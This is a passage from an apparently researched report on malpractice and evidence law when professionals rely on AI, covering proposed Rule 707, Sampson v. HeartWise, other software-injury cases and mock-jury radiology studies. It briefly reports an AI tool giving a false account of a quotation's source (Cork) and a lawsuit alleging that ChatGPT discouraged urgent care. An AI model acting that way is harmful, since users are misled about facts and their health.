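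The most important difference from negligence is that a party offering an expert's opinion has to prove that it is reliable, so if nobody can explain the AI tool, the doubt counts against the side that used it. In a malpractice claim, the patient has to prove that the doctor was careless, so the same doubt may protect the doctor. *Weber* would therefore be a poor precedent for a patient who argued that a doctor was negligent simply because the doctor could not explain a risk score.

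Ranson's case helps show what a careful expert should do. He used Copilot to check his own work, but a second answer from an unknown method adds little confidence to the first. He needed a calculation that he could repeat in front of the judge, with each assumption stated and justified. If he still wanted to mention Copilot, he should have kept a record of his question and its answer. Checking a result against another source shows only that the two agree. Ranson also had to explain why his method suited the facts, and his choice of fund and starting date would have failed that test even if his arithmetic had been perfect.

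### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output that reaches the jury without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program and knows nothing about how it works. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and rewrote it after public comment. *Proposed New FRE 707* (UIC Law Library) reproduces the original text, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the revision.

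| | Published for comment, August 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, where Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave it | "A product of artificial intelligence" offered in the same circumstances |
| What the judge must find | That it "satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)" | The same four requirements, written out |
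| Need for an expert | Not mentioned | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Warning to the other side | Not mentioned | Reasonable notice |
| Exceptions | Basic scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

The argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by presenting AI output without one. A program, unlike an expert, cannot be cross-examined. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

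Opponents doubted that the problem was real or that this rule would solve it. One witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published in January. Both accounts may be correct, because facial recognition is not generative AI. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 is already sufficient, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, while the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, thought the proposal too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated and feared that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

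The revision addresses the problem of the printout by naming AI instead of machines, and it removes much of the incentive to do without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution in an abstract that appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He would apply the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, to an AI's statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination.

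No version of Rule 707 is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before seeking further comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, for the next comment period, which opened in August. The committee scheduled an October symposium to ask, among other things, whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the judiciary's AI project.

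The rule would probably change few malpractice trials even if it passed, because the parties usually call experts and Rule 702 already applies to them. The committee's draft note on opaque systems is more useful here. Under it, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a judge should usually find that the party offering them has not shown a reliable method. But an expert may overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

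### Asking a doctor or lawyer to explain the tool

No reported decision appears to have required doctors or lawyers to explain how a model reached its answer before relying on it in their work. Judges have demanded that lawyers explain their own conduct, as in *Whiting* and *Cork*. Lawyers who had read every case they cited could have satisfied those judges without knowing anything about language models.

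Doctors face a stricter test when they testify as experts than when they treat patients. A radiologist who told a jury that a scan showed cancer because a program had marked it would have to show that the program was reliable, though they may act on the same mark at work without anyone asking for that proof.

It would be reasonable to extend the courtroom test to clinicians if it required them to know what the tool is for, what data went in and how well it performed on similar patients. They could not be expected to trace the computation for some tools, since even the developers can't do that. Asking the program to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. In *Cork*, the program's account of where its quotation had come from was false. When Schopf asked Copilot whether it was reliable, it replied "you bet" and recommended a second opinion. He took its answers as a sign that the developers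 knew it needed supervision, but the answers were not evidence of its accuracy.

Medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because trials show it works, although researchers still dispute how. Requiring an explanation could also hurt patients. If an opaque program misses five cancers in a hundred and an explainable one misses eight, a rule that allowed only the explainable program would leave three more cancers in every hundred undiagnosed.

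Validation studies are an imperfect substitute for an explanation, however, because they report averages, which can hide poor results for a particular group. A program that is right for 95 per cent of patients overall could be right for only 60 per cent of a group that makes up a tenth of them, if it is right for about 99 per cent of everyone else. The draft note therefore tells judges to ask whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances.

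Under the same note, judges should also consider what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Malpractice claims often come to trial years after the treatment, and reproducing the output may be difficult by then because the developer may have replaced the model several times. Unless the hospital recorded the version, the inputs and the output, the patient's expert may have nothing to test.

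## Clinicians who relied on software: Sampson v. HeartWise and earlier cases

Hospitals use AI widely, but American courts have published very few malpractice rulings about clinicians who relied on it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts see few established precedents even in radiology, where AI is common. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a final judgment on whether a doctor was negligent to follow or reject a machine-learning system's output. The closest decisions involve simpler software, and most decide only whether a claim can go to trial.

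No licensing board appears to have published a decision that depended on when a reasonable professional should accept, verify or reject a tool's recommendation. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's August 2026 talk for regulators, listed that question among the risks facing boards.

Court opinions are scarce partly because cases take years. The patient in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the best-known case, visited a clinic in 2015, and the Alabama Supreme Court did not rule until 2023. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello also notes in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that few negligent injuries lead to a claim. Claims that settle usually produce no opinion.

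Several newer suits target companies. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two patients in Texas who had strokes after sinus operations and are suing Acclarent, the company behind the TruDi surgical navigation system. They claim that the system's AI contributed to their injuries, which Acclarent denies. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* predicts that the suit will test whether product liability law reaches a chatbot's design. The suit will probably do little to clarify the standard of care for doctors, because the advice Winters complains of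 came directly from the chatbot.

### What happened to Joshua Sampson

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died the previous December of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which had licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company.

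According to the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (published on FindLaw), clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Austin. Employees there entered them into the company's software, which applied screening protocols and labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. The software was closer to a fixed formula than to a modern machine-learning system.

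Sampson's report listed both of his main heart tests as normal. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, himself, and the report repeated his conclusion. The ultrasound result, however, came from the software, which classified the measurements that the clinic's ultrasonographer took of the left ventricle as within the normal range. Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, according to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

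Saylor reviewed the finished report. In September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson and his mother, who testified that the nurse had in effect given him a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition that thickens the heart muscle, had caused a fatal disturbance of his heart rhythm.

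### The ruling for each defendant

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued the company, the clinic and both doctors. The trial judge dismissed all her claims before trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision in May 2023.

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Dismissal upheld. Reading scans, diagnosing and referring were the doctors' job, and there was no evidence that HeartWise had done its own job badly | Claim revived. A jury could find that the company's website helped persuade Sampson to go |
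| Isaac Health | Claim revived. The clinic had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it | Dismissal upheld. Sampson saw the clinic's sign and brochure only after he arrived, and nothing showed that he would have left without them |
| Dr Nixon | Claim revived, for the same reason as the clinic's | Not alleged |
| Dr Saylor | Claim revived, for the same reason as the clinic's | Not alleged |

The court revived the negligence claims against Nixon, Saylor and their clinic because of a procedural mistake, so it did not decide that a doctor must examine the basis for a software label. One justice would have left the claims dismissed because the widow had not first raised the mistake with the trial judge.

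Later accounts have made the ruling sound broader than it was. Mello and Guha (2024) write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that the case went forward on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's recommendation. The plaintiff made similar allegations, but the court did not consider whether they were strong enough for trial. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that HeartWise, the developer, escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. That was one reason the negligence claim failed, but the company still had to face the fraud claim.

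HeartWise compared its program to an x-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The licence provided that Isaac Health "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the judges used the licence to work out which tasks HeartWise had taken on. They accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and they treated correct data entry and accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. The widow had not alleged a failure in either, and her experts did not describe one. A patient who could prove that the protocols were wrong would have a better claim, even under the same licence.

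The court also relied on Alabama's Medical Liability Act. The widow's complaints concerned medical care, which the Act governs, and she had conceded that the Act did not apply to HeartWise. A court elsewhere might not reach the same result.

### Checks the clinic could have made

The most damaging evidence against the clinic concerned its use of the software on a 29-year-old, more than the software's accuracy. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist who testified for the widow, said that HeartWise had built the program for people in their fifties. It looked for narrowed neck arteries and swelling in the body's main artery, which almost never occur at 29. Salloum blamed Isaac Health for using it on Sampson and said explicitly that he was not criticising HeartWise.

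The ultrasound also examined only the left ventricle, although the father's defect had been in the right. Anyone who compared the family's reason for coming with the list of tests could have seen the omission without knowing how the software worked. The same is true of the mistake in the *Milbank Quarterly* article's example, in which a hospital used a blood-pressure algorithm on the wrong patients.

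It is less clear whether reading the ultrasound images would have helped. The widow alleged that they were abnormal, but her family-medicine expert never testified that HeartWise's report should have flagged a problem. The expert also agreed with Nixon and Saylor that the EKG looked normal, while Salloum thought its quality was so poor that he would have repeated it. The widow would have to show that a proper work-up would have found the condition and led to an implanted defibrillator in time. If the clinic had not referred Sampson until the September visit, specialists would have had seventeen days to do both.

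### A doctor who followed the program

An older New Jersey case is a better example of a doctor acting on a program's advice. Melissa Sotillo, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, was treating Michelle Skounakis for weight loss with a computer program from a company called Dr. G's. She first prescribed phendimetrazine, a diet drug. After almost six months Skounakis stopped losing weight, and Sotillo followed the program's advice and added Cytomel, a thyroid drug. Skounakis died of a blocked heart artery within fifteen days.

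The cardiologist Bruce Decter, the expert for Skounakis's widower, said that Sotillo had not taken a full history or done a full physical examination. He added that her body mass index was below the threshold of 30 on the program's own consent form, and that Sotillo did not know Cytomel carried a prominent warning about its use for weight loss. The trial judge barred Decter's testimony, partly because he was not a software expert, and the claims then failed for lack of expert support.

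In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the Superior Court of New Jersey's appellate division reversed this and sent the case back for trial. It held that Decter did not need to understand the software, because he objected to the two drugs the program had recommended together. This reasoning can help patients who sue over opaque systems, since an expert can show that a recommendation was bad medicine without explaining how the computer arrived at it.

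The judges also let Decter testify that Dr. G's own negligence had caused the death, so the developer remained in the suit, unlike HeartWise. Holland & Knight (2018) questioned how a patient can prove causation against a supplier whose program advises the doctor, since Skounakis could not have obtained either drug without Sotillo's prescription. But Sotillo was following the program, and a death can have more than one legal cause, so the prescription doesn't make the program irrelevant.

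The ruling did not find anyone negligent, and it is not binding precedent. But it suggests that a doctor whose only defense was that the program had recommended the drug would be hard to defend, because the warning was on the drug's label and body mass index can be calculated from height and weight.

### A pharmacy that overrode a correct alert

In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs*, the computer was right. Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can react dangerously with other medicines. In February 1992 he caught a cold, and a doctor prescribed Tavist-D, a decongestant, although the doctor's notes mentioned Parnate. Baker took the prescription to the Michigan pharmacy that had supplied his Parnate eleven days earlier.

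The pharmacy's computer system, Arbortech Plus, detected the conflict and printed the letter "I" beside the price on the label. The pharmacist, Penelope Serafim, testified that she never saw an alert, probably because a technician had overridden it. She knew the two drugs were dangerous together and would not have supplied the decongestant if she had known about the Parnate. Baker took both and had a stroke.

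The trial judge held that the pharmacy owed no duty and that any fault lay with the doctor. Michigan courts had generally not required pharmacists to question a valid prescription. But in *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc.* (1996), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the pharmacy had voluntarily taken on a duty to use its system with due care by installing it and running commercials promising that its pharmacists would know about possible interactions. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without finding that anyone had been careless.

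An awkward consequence of the decision is that a pharmacy with no safety software might owe its customers less than one that bought some. The title of *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Eldridge and Smith, 1998) puts this as a warning to pharmacists to "beware" of assuming the duty. The consequence is less troubling because the court relied on the pharmacy's advertising. Baker knew that cold medicines could harm him, and a jury could find that he trusted the pharmacy to catch a conflict because it had said it would. One judge of the Michigan Court of Appeals (2005) later proposed extending the duty beyond the circumstances of *Baker*.

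Overriding an alert is often reasonable. Nine pharmacists from one chain judged 81 per cent of drug-interaction alerts insignificant, according to *Community pharmacists receive many computer-generated alerts about drug-drug interactions*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. At that rate, someone who clears a hundred alerts unread dismisses about nineteen that deserve attention. The problem at Arbor Drugs was that the alert never reached the person who could recognise it as serious. Sending the most dangerous combinations to the pharmacist would have taken little effort and, if Serafim's account is right, would have prevented the stroke.

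A pharmacist who sees a warning and ignores it has a weaker defense. *Overriding a Computer Alert Leads to Liability* (Fink, 2009) describes a customer who refilled a prescription for the painkiller tramadol and brought one for methadone to the same pharmacy the next day. The pharmacist ignored the computer's alert, and the customer died of an overdose.

Price, Gerke and Cohen later predicted that doctors would probably be liable for following bad advice to depart from ordinary care, as Sotillo allegedly did, and for rejecting good advice to stay within it, as Arbor's technician probably did. Both cases fit the prediction but do not confirm it, because neither court reached a final decision on fault.

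### Fifty-one decisions about software injuries

Because so few AI cases were available, Mello and Neel Guha, a computer scientist and law student, looked at software in general. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions, some outside medicine, about physical injuries from AI or other software. They found that the medical cases fell into three groups.

One group of cases involved software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen in a drug-management program allegedly led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A second group, which includes *Sampson*, involved software that clinicians consulted when deciding on care. The remaining cases involved software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming a pump,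 which then delivered a lethal dose of morphine.

The obstacles plaintiffs faced depended on whom they sued. When they sued developers, courts hesitated to apply product liability law because software is not a tangible object. Federal law also blocks state-law claims over some devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Most states require the patient to describe a reasonable, safer alternative design as well as show that the software gave a wrong answer, which is difficult for a patient who cannot examine how the model works.

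Patients who sue a doctor have to show that it was unreasonable to follow or reject the tool's output. This is difficult if the tool works well for most people and badly for a few, because the doctor may have had no reason to expect it to fail for a particular patient. Causation is also a problem, according to Mello's slides. If clinicians do better with the tool than without it, a patient whom the tool failed might have suffered the same injury even if the doctor hadn't used it.

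Guha told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that courts were handling AI much like traditional software. This approach makes cases such as *Skounakis* and *Baker* more useful as precedents, but it could mislead a judge who assumes that a doctor can check a machine-learning score as easily as a drug label.

Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge the legal risk of a tool by four factors:

- how likely it is to make errors, and of what kind
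- how likely a person or another system is to catch an error in time
- how much harm an uncaught error would do
- how likely an injured patient is to win compensation

By these measures the screening in *Sampson* was riskier than it looked, because the program did not suit the patient and a missed heart condition could be fatal. But the clinic had a good opportunity to catch a mistake, since four weeks passed between the tests and the follow-up visit, while a nurse responding to a sepsis alert may have minutes.

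The last factor reflects a hospital's exposure to lawsuits and is a poor measure of safety. Mello's slides include patient characteristics that make a case attractive to lawyers. A hospital that considered only this factor could treat a tool as low-risk because the patients the tool harmed were unlikely to sue.

Because the study covers only disputes that produced a judicial decision, it can serve as a guide to arguments but can't show how often software injures patients or how often patients win. In the journal version, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha call the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

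### How liability reaches the clinician

Software developers may try to borrow the learned intermediary doctrine, a defence American drug companies have long used. Under this doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug must warn the doctor about the drug's dangers but usually need not warn the patient. The doctor is expected to weigh the warning against the patient's needs and pass on what matters. If the company warned the doctor adequately, an injured patient's claim against it for failure to warn will usually fail, which leaves the doctor as the main target of a lawsuit.

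Some courts extend this protection to pharmacies. U.S. Pharmacist's *Duty to Warn Fulfilled* describes a woman taking lithium whose doctor prescribed atenolol for high blood pressure. The pharmacy's computer had flagged the interaction between the two drugs, but the court held that the pharmacy had no duty to warn her. The court in *Baker* reached a different result because the pharmacy had promised to do more.

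The same argument would apply to developers of decision support software, which leaves the final decision to a clinician. The developer tells the hospital which patients the tool suits and how often it is wrong, and the clinician, who knows the patient, decides whether to act on the output. The court in *Sampson* reached a similar result for HeartWise based on the licence and the limits of the widow's allegations, without relying on the doctrine.

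A licence does not bind the patient, who never signed it, but a court may treat what each company agreed to do as the boundary of that company's duties. The licence can also decide who ultimately pays. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to insist on terms that make developers cover errors in a model's output, while hospitals cover errors from misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get such terms because so many developers want their business. An employed doctor usually has no part in those negotiations but is still accountable for the clinical decision.

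The doctrine protects a company only if it gave the doctor an adequate warning, so a developer that hid poor results for older patients could not rely on it. Because the doctrine concerns warnings, it does not by itself defeat a claim that the product was badly designed. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds that no clear framework has yet emerged for claims against AI developers.

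### Whether clinicians can judge the output independently

The doctrine makes sense only if the doctor can add something to the maker's warning, as doctors usually can with drugs. A doctor who reads that a medicine endangers people with kidney disease can test the patient's kidney function before prescribing it.

In the three software cases, too, the clinicians could mostly have found the errors from ordinary sources. Sotillo could have read the drug's label, and Serafim already knew about the interaction. Saylor or a cardiologist could have looked at the ultrasound images, and the clinic knew Sampson's age and family history. The cases are therefore good precedents for patients when a clinician could have found the error in an ordinary source, but weak support for blaming a clinician who had no such source.

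Mello's slides describe a much harder, hypothetical case. A hospital tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every fifteen minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis reaches 25 per cent. It replaces a less accurate method in which nurses assessed every patient at the start of a shift. One patient has unusual vital signs because of his underlying conditions and recent surgery. The tool never sends an alert, and he dies of sepsis. The nurse had no recommendation to evaluate, and the hospital had introduced the tool partly so that nurses would not have to screen every patient themselves.

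More independent judgment would not necessarily have helped. Suppose that a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95 per cent of patients and a clinician working alone does so for 85 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. The tool is right and the clinician wrong for 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25 per cent of patients. The reverse is true for 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25 per cent. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is right is

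0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0425) ≈ 0.77

A clinician who always preferred their own view would therefore be wrong in about three disagreements out of four, and one who always deferred would never correct the tool. To improve on the tool, a clinician has to know which disagreements it tends to get wrong. A nurse who knew the tool performed badly after surgery would have had reason to watch this patient more closely. The hospital could have warned her of this if it had measured the tool's results on its own surgical patients.

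Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics, told Kusterbeck that clinicians should scrutinise every computer-generated conclusion as they would the work of a new nurse or resident. The advice is sensible when a doctor can compare a diagnosis with the patient. It is harder to follow with a risk score, because a supervisor can ask a resident what they saw and examine the same evidence, but a score may come with no reasons. The American Medical Association, which wants laws to protect doctors from liability for AI errors, warns that a system may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis. According to Bettelheim, the doctor may then be unable to verify what information the system used.

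The Texas lawsuits over sinus surgery could severely test the doctrine's premise. The surgeon used TruDi to confirm the position of instruments inside the patients' heads. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", though Reuters could not see the records. If that is right, the surgeon was relying on the system for the information he would have needed to catch any mistake it made. He might still have had other ways to protect the patient, such as stopping when the anatomy looked wrong, and the claim that the software misled him remains unproven.

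A court could keep the learned intermediary doctrine for AI but require developers who invoke it to tell hospitals whom they trained the system on, how it performed for different groups, and which situations cause it to fail. With that information, a clinician can judge whether the tool suits the patient, even if nobody can check the particular answer. Without it, the clinician lacks the knowledge the doctrine assumes, and there is little reason to let the developer pass on its duty to warn the patient.

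## Mock juries and radiologists who disagree with AI

Because there are almost no verdicts, researchers have given members of the public short descriptions of invented malpractice cases and asked who should win. The best-known studies involve radiologists, because hospitals already use AI to flag suspicious scans. These survey answers have no legal force, but they are among the best available evidence of how American jurors might react to a doctor who overruled an AI.

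### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults living in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one of the two cases, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist overlooked lung cancer, and the patient died after treatment started late. Participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. They therefore judged breach alone, not whether a correct reading would have changed the outcome.

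Each case had five versions. In the first, nobody used AI. In two others, an AI system missed the abnormality too, and in the last two, the system flagged it. One version in each pair gave the system's error rate.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the case of the missed bleed, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when nobody had used AI. The share was 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9 per cent when the AI had flagged it. Support for the patient was therefore about 17 percentage points higher when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, but only about six points lower when it agreed. In the cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed.

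Hearing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain a bleed. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't hear the rate. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, the relevant figure was the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Bernstein told the *American Journal of Managed Care* (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

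He suspects that people think of AI as magic and expect it to be right every time. That would explain why they punish a radiologist for ignoring a flag, and why they are more lenient when they know the AI's error rate. It explains the other result less well. If jurors thought the AI was perfect, they should have seen its missing the bleed as strong evidence that nobody could have spotted it, and learning that it makes mistakes should have weakened the defence. Perhaps they took a low false omission rate to mean that the bleed was unusually hard to spot.

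### What the flag meant at the time

Jurors who hear only that "the AI flagged the scan" don't learn how often its flags are right, which is the fact they need most. That depends on the program's sensitivity (the share of scans with a bleed that it flags), its specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag), and how common bleeds are among the patients scanned.

Suppose that 1 scan in 100 has a bleed, and that the program has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Among 10,000 scans, 100 have bleeds and the program flags 95 of them. It also flags 10 per cent of the 9,900 scans without bleeds, which is 990 false alarms. The share of flags that are true is

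95 / (95 + 990) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. The accuracy figures are realistic. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies of clinical use with sensitivities of 92 to 98.1 per cent and specificities of 89.7 to 96 per cent. The share of true flags is often much higher than 9 per cent, though, because many hospitals scan patients who are more likely to have a bleed.

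*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* covers 2,153 scans, and its figures imply that about 15 per cent of them showed a bleed.

| | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were true |
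|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| Stockholm, weakest product | 4.5% | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Stockholm, best product | 4.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| Comparison with residents | About 15% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

The program in the last row raised false alarms on healthy scans twice as often as the weakest Stockholm product, but a larger share of its flags were correct because a larger share of its patients had bleeds. If only 1 scan in 100 had a bleed, about half the flags from even the best Stockholm product would be false.

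In the worked example, warnings like the one the radiologist saw are false about ten times in eleven. But by the time of a trial, everyone in the courtroom knows that the patient had a bleed, so it is natural to picture the radiologist ignoring a reliable warning. The jury also doesn't hear about the 990 patients whose flags the radiologist was right to dismiss.

Which error rate jurors hear also matters. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall and one of Bernstein's co-authors, said in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that telling juries "simple things like false positive rates" can strongly affect how they see liability. The program in the example has a false positive rate of 10 per cent, because it flags a tenth of the healthy scans. A juror who heard only that figure might conclude that nine flags in ten are right, when 91 per cent of them are wrong. Giving jurors this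 second figure, the false discovery rate, prevents the mistake, but it is accurate only for a hospital with a similar share of bleeds.

A defence lawyer could mislead the jury in the opposite direction, by treating a 9 per cent chance of a brain bleed as small enough to ignore. It is nine times the chance before the flag, and far too high to ignore when the patient is about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse. Looking again takes a few minutes, so under the Hand formula the radiologist plainly has to do it. If the radiologist looks carefully, finds 90 per cent of the flagged bleeds and correctly dismisses every false alarm, about 1 in 105 dismissed flags will still be missed bleeds. A radiologist can therefore do everything properly, overrule the AI and occasionally be wrong.

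How suspicious a jury should be when a radiologist overrules a flag depends on the product. In Stockholm, the on-call radiologists missed 24 of the 176 bleeds while working without AI. The best product, Aidoc's, flagged 17 of those and raised 39 false alarms in the whole sample. When it flagged a scan that the on-call radiologist had cleared, it was right at least 30 per cent of the time. One competitor caught 3 of the missed bleeds and raised 94 false alarms, so its equivalent minimum is about 3 per cent. A radiologist therefore needs much better reasons to dismiss Aidoc's flags than the competitor's.

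### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 Bernstein's team published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, that varied the radiologist's routine. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug for strokes caused by clots. It worsened the bleed and left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

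In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. This differs from the double reading used in some countries' cancer screening, where two radiologists examine each image.

In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the images once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did so when the radiologist had read them twice. Given the sample sizes, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses the result near the top of the article, but its later figures match the preprint.

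The share after two readings is close to the 56 per cent in the first experiment's version without AI, so the extra reading seems to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It is hard to see why it should, because both radiologists examined the scan exactly once with the flag in view, and that reading was the most likely to find a flagged bleed. The extra reading came earlier, when there was no flag to follow up, and missing a bleed twice is arguably worse than missing it once.

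AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second does not fit this case, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the AI. The researchers did not explore the reasons, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The two versions differ both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's. The preprint acknowledges that the early, independent view may be the factor that matters.

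An independent first reading can be a real review because it gives the radiologist an opinion that the AI has not influenced. This should matter most when the AI has missed something, although the experiment did not cover that situation. But a hospital could also adopt the routine because it looks good in court. Even if the software hides the AI's result until the radiologist records a first impression, a busy radiologist can click "no bleed" after three seconds and move on. The mock jurors knew only how many times the radiologist had read the scan, but a real jury might also see how long each reading took if the hospital kept the log.

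Bernstein presents the second reading as a trade-off because it takes longer but should reduce liability. For the patient in his example, the radiologist would use that time better by returning to the spot the AI had marked and working out what had triggered the flag. That is often possible, since Järlevi and colleagues traced most of the false alarms to recognisable causes, such as normal folds between the halves of the brain, calcium deposits and image artefacts, and found many of them easy for a person to dismiss. One product also marked 17 spots where the reviewers could find nothing to explain the flag. A radiologist could record that such a spot looked normal, but not why the program had flagged it.

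### Accepting and rejecting advice about a dose

In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the chemotherapy example that Price, Gerke and Cohen had used to set out the four situations a doctor may face. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. A hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

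In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German samples. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the German doctors stood in for the experts whose opinions usually decide cases there. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings being better for the doctor.

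| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

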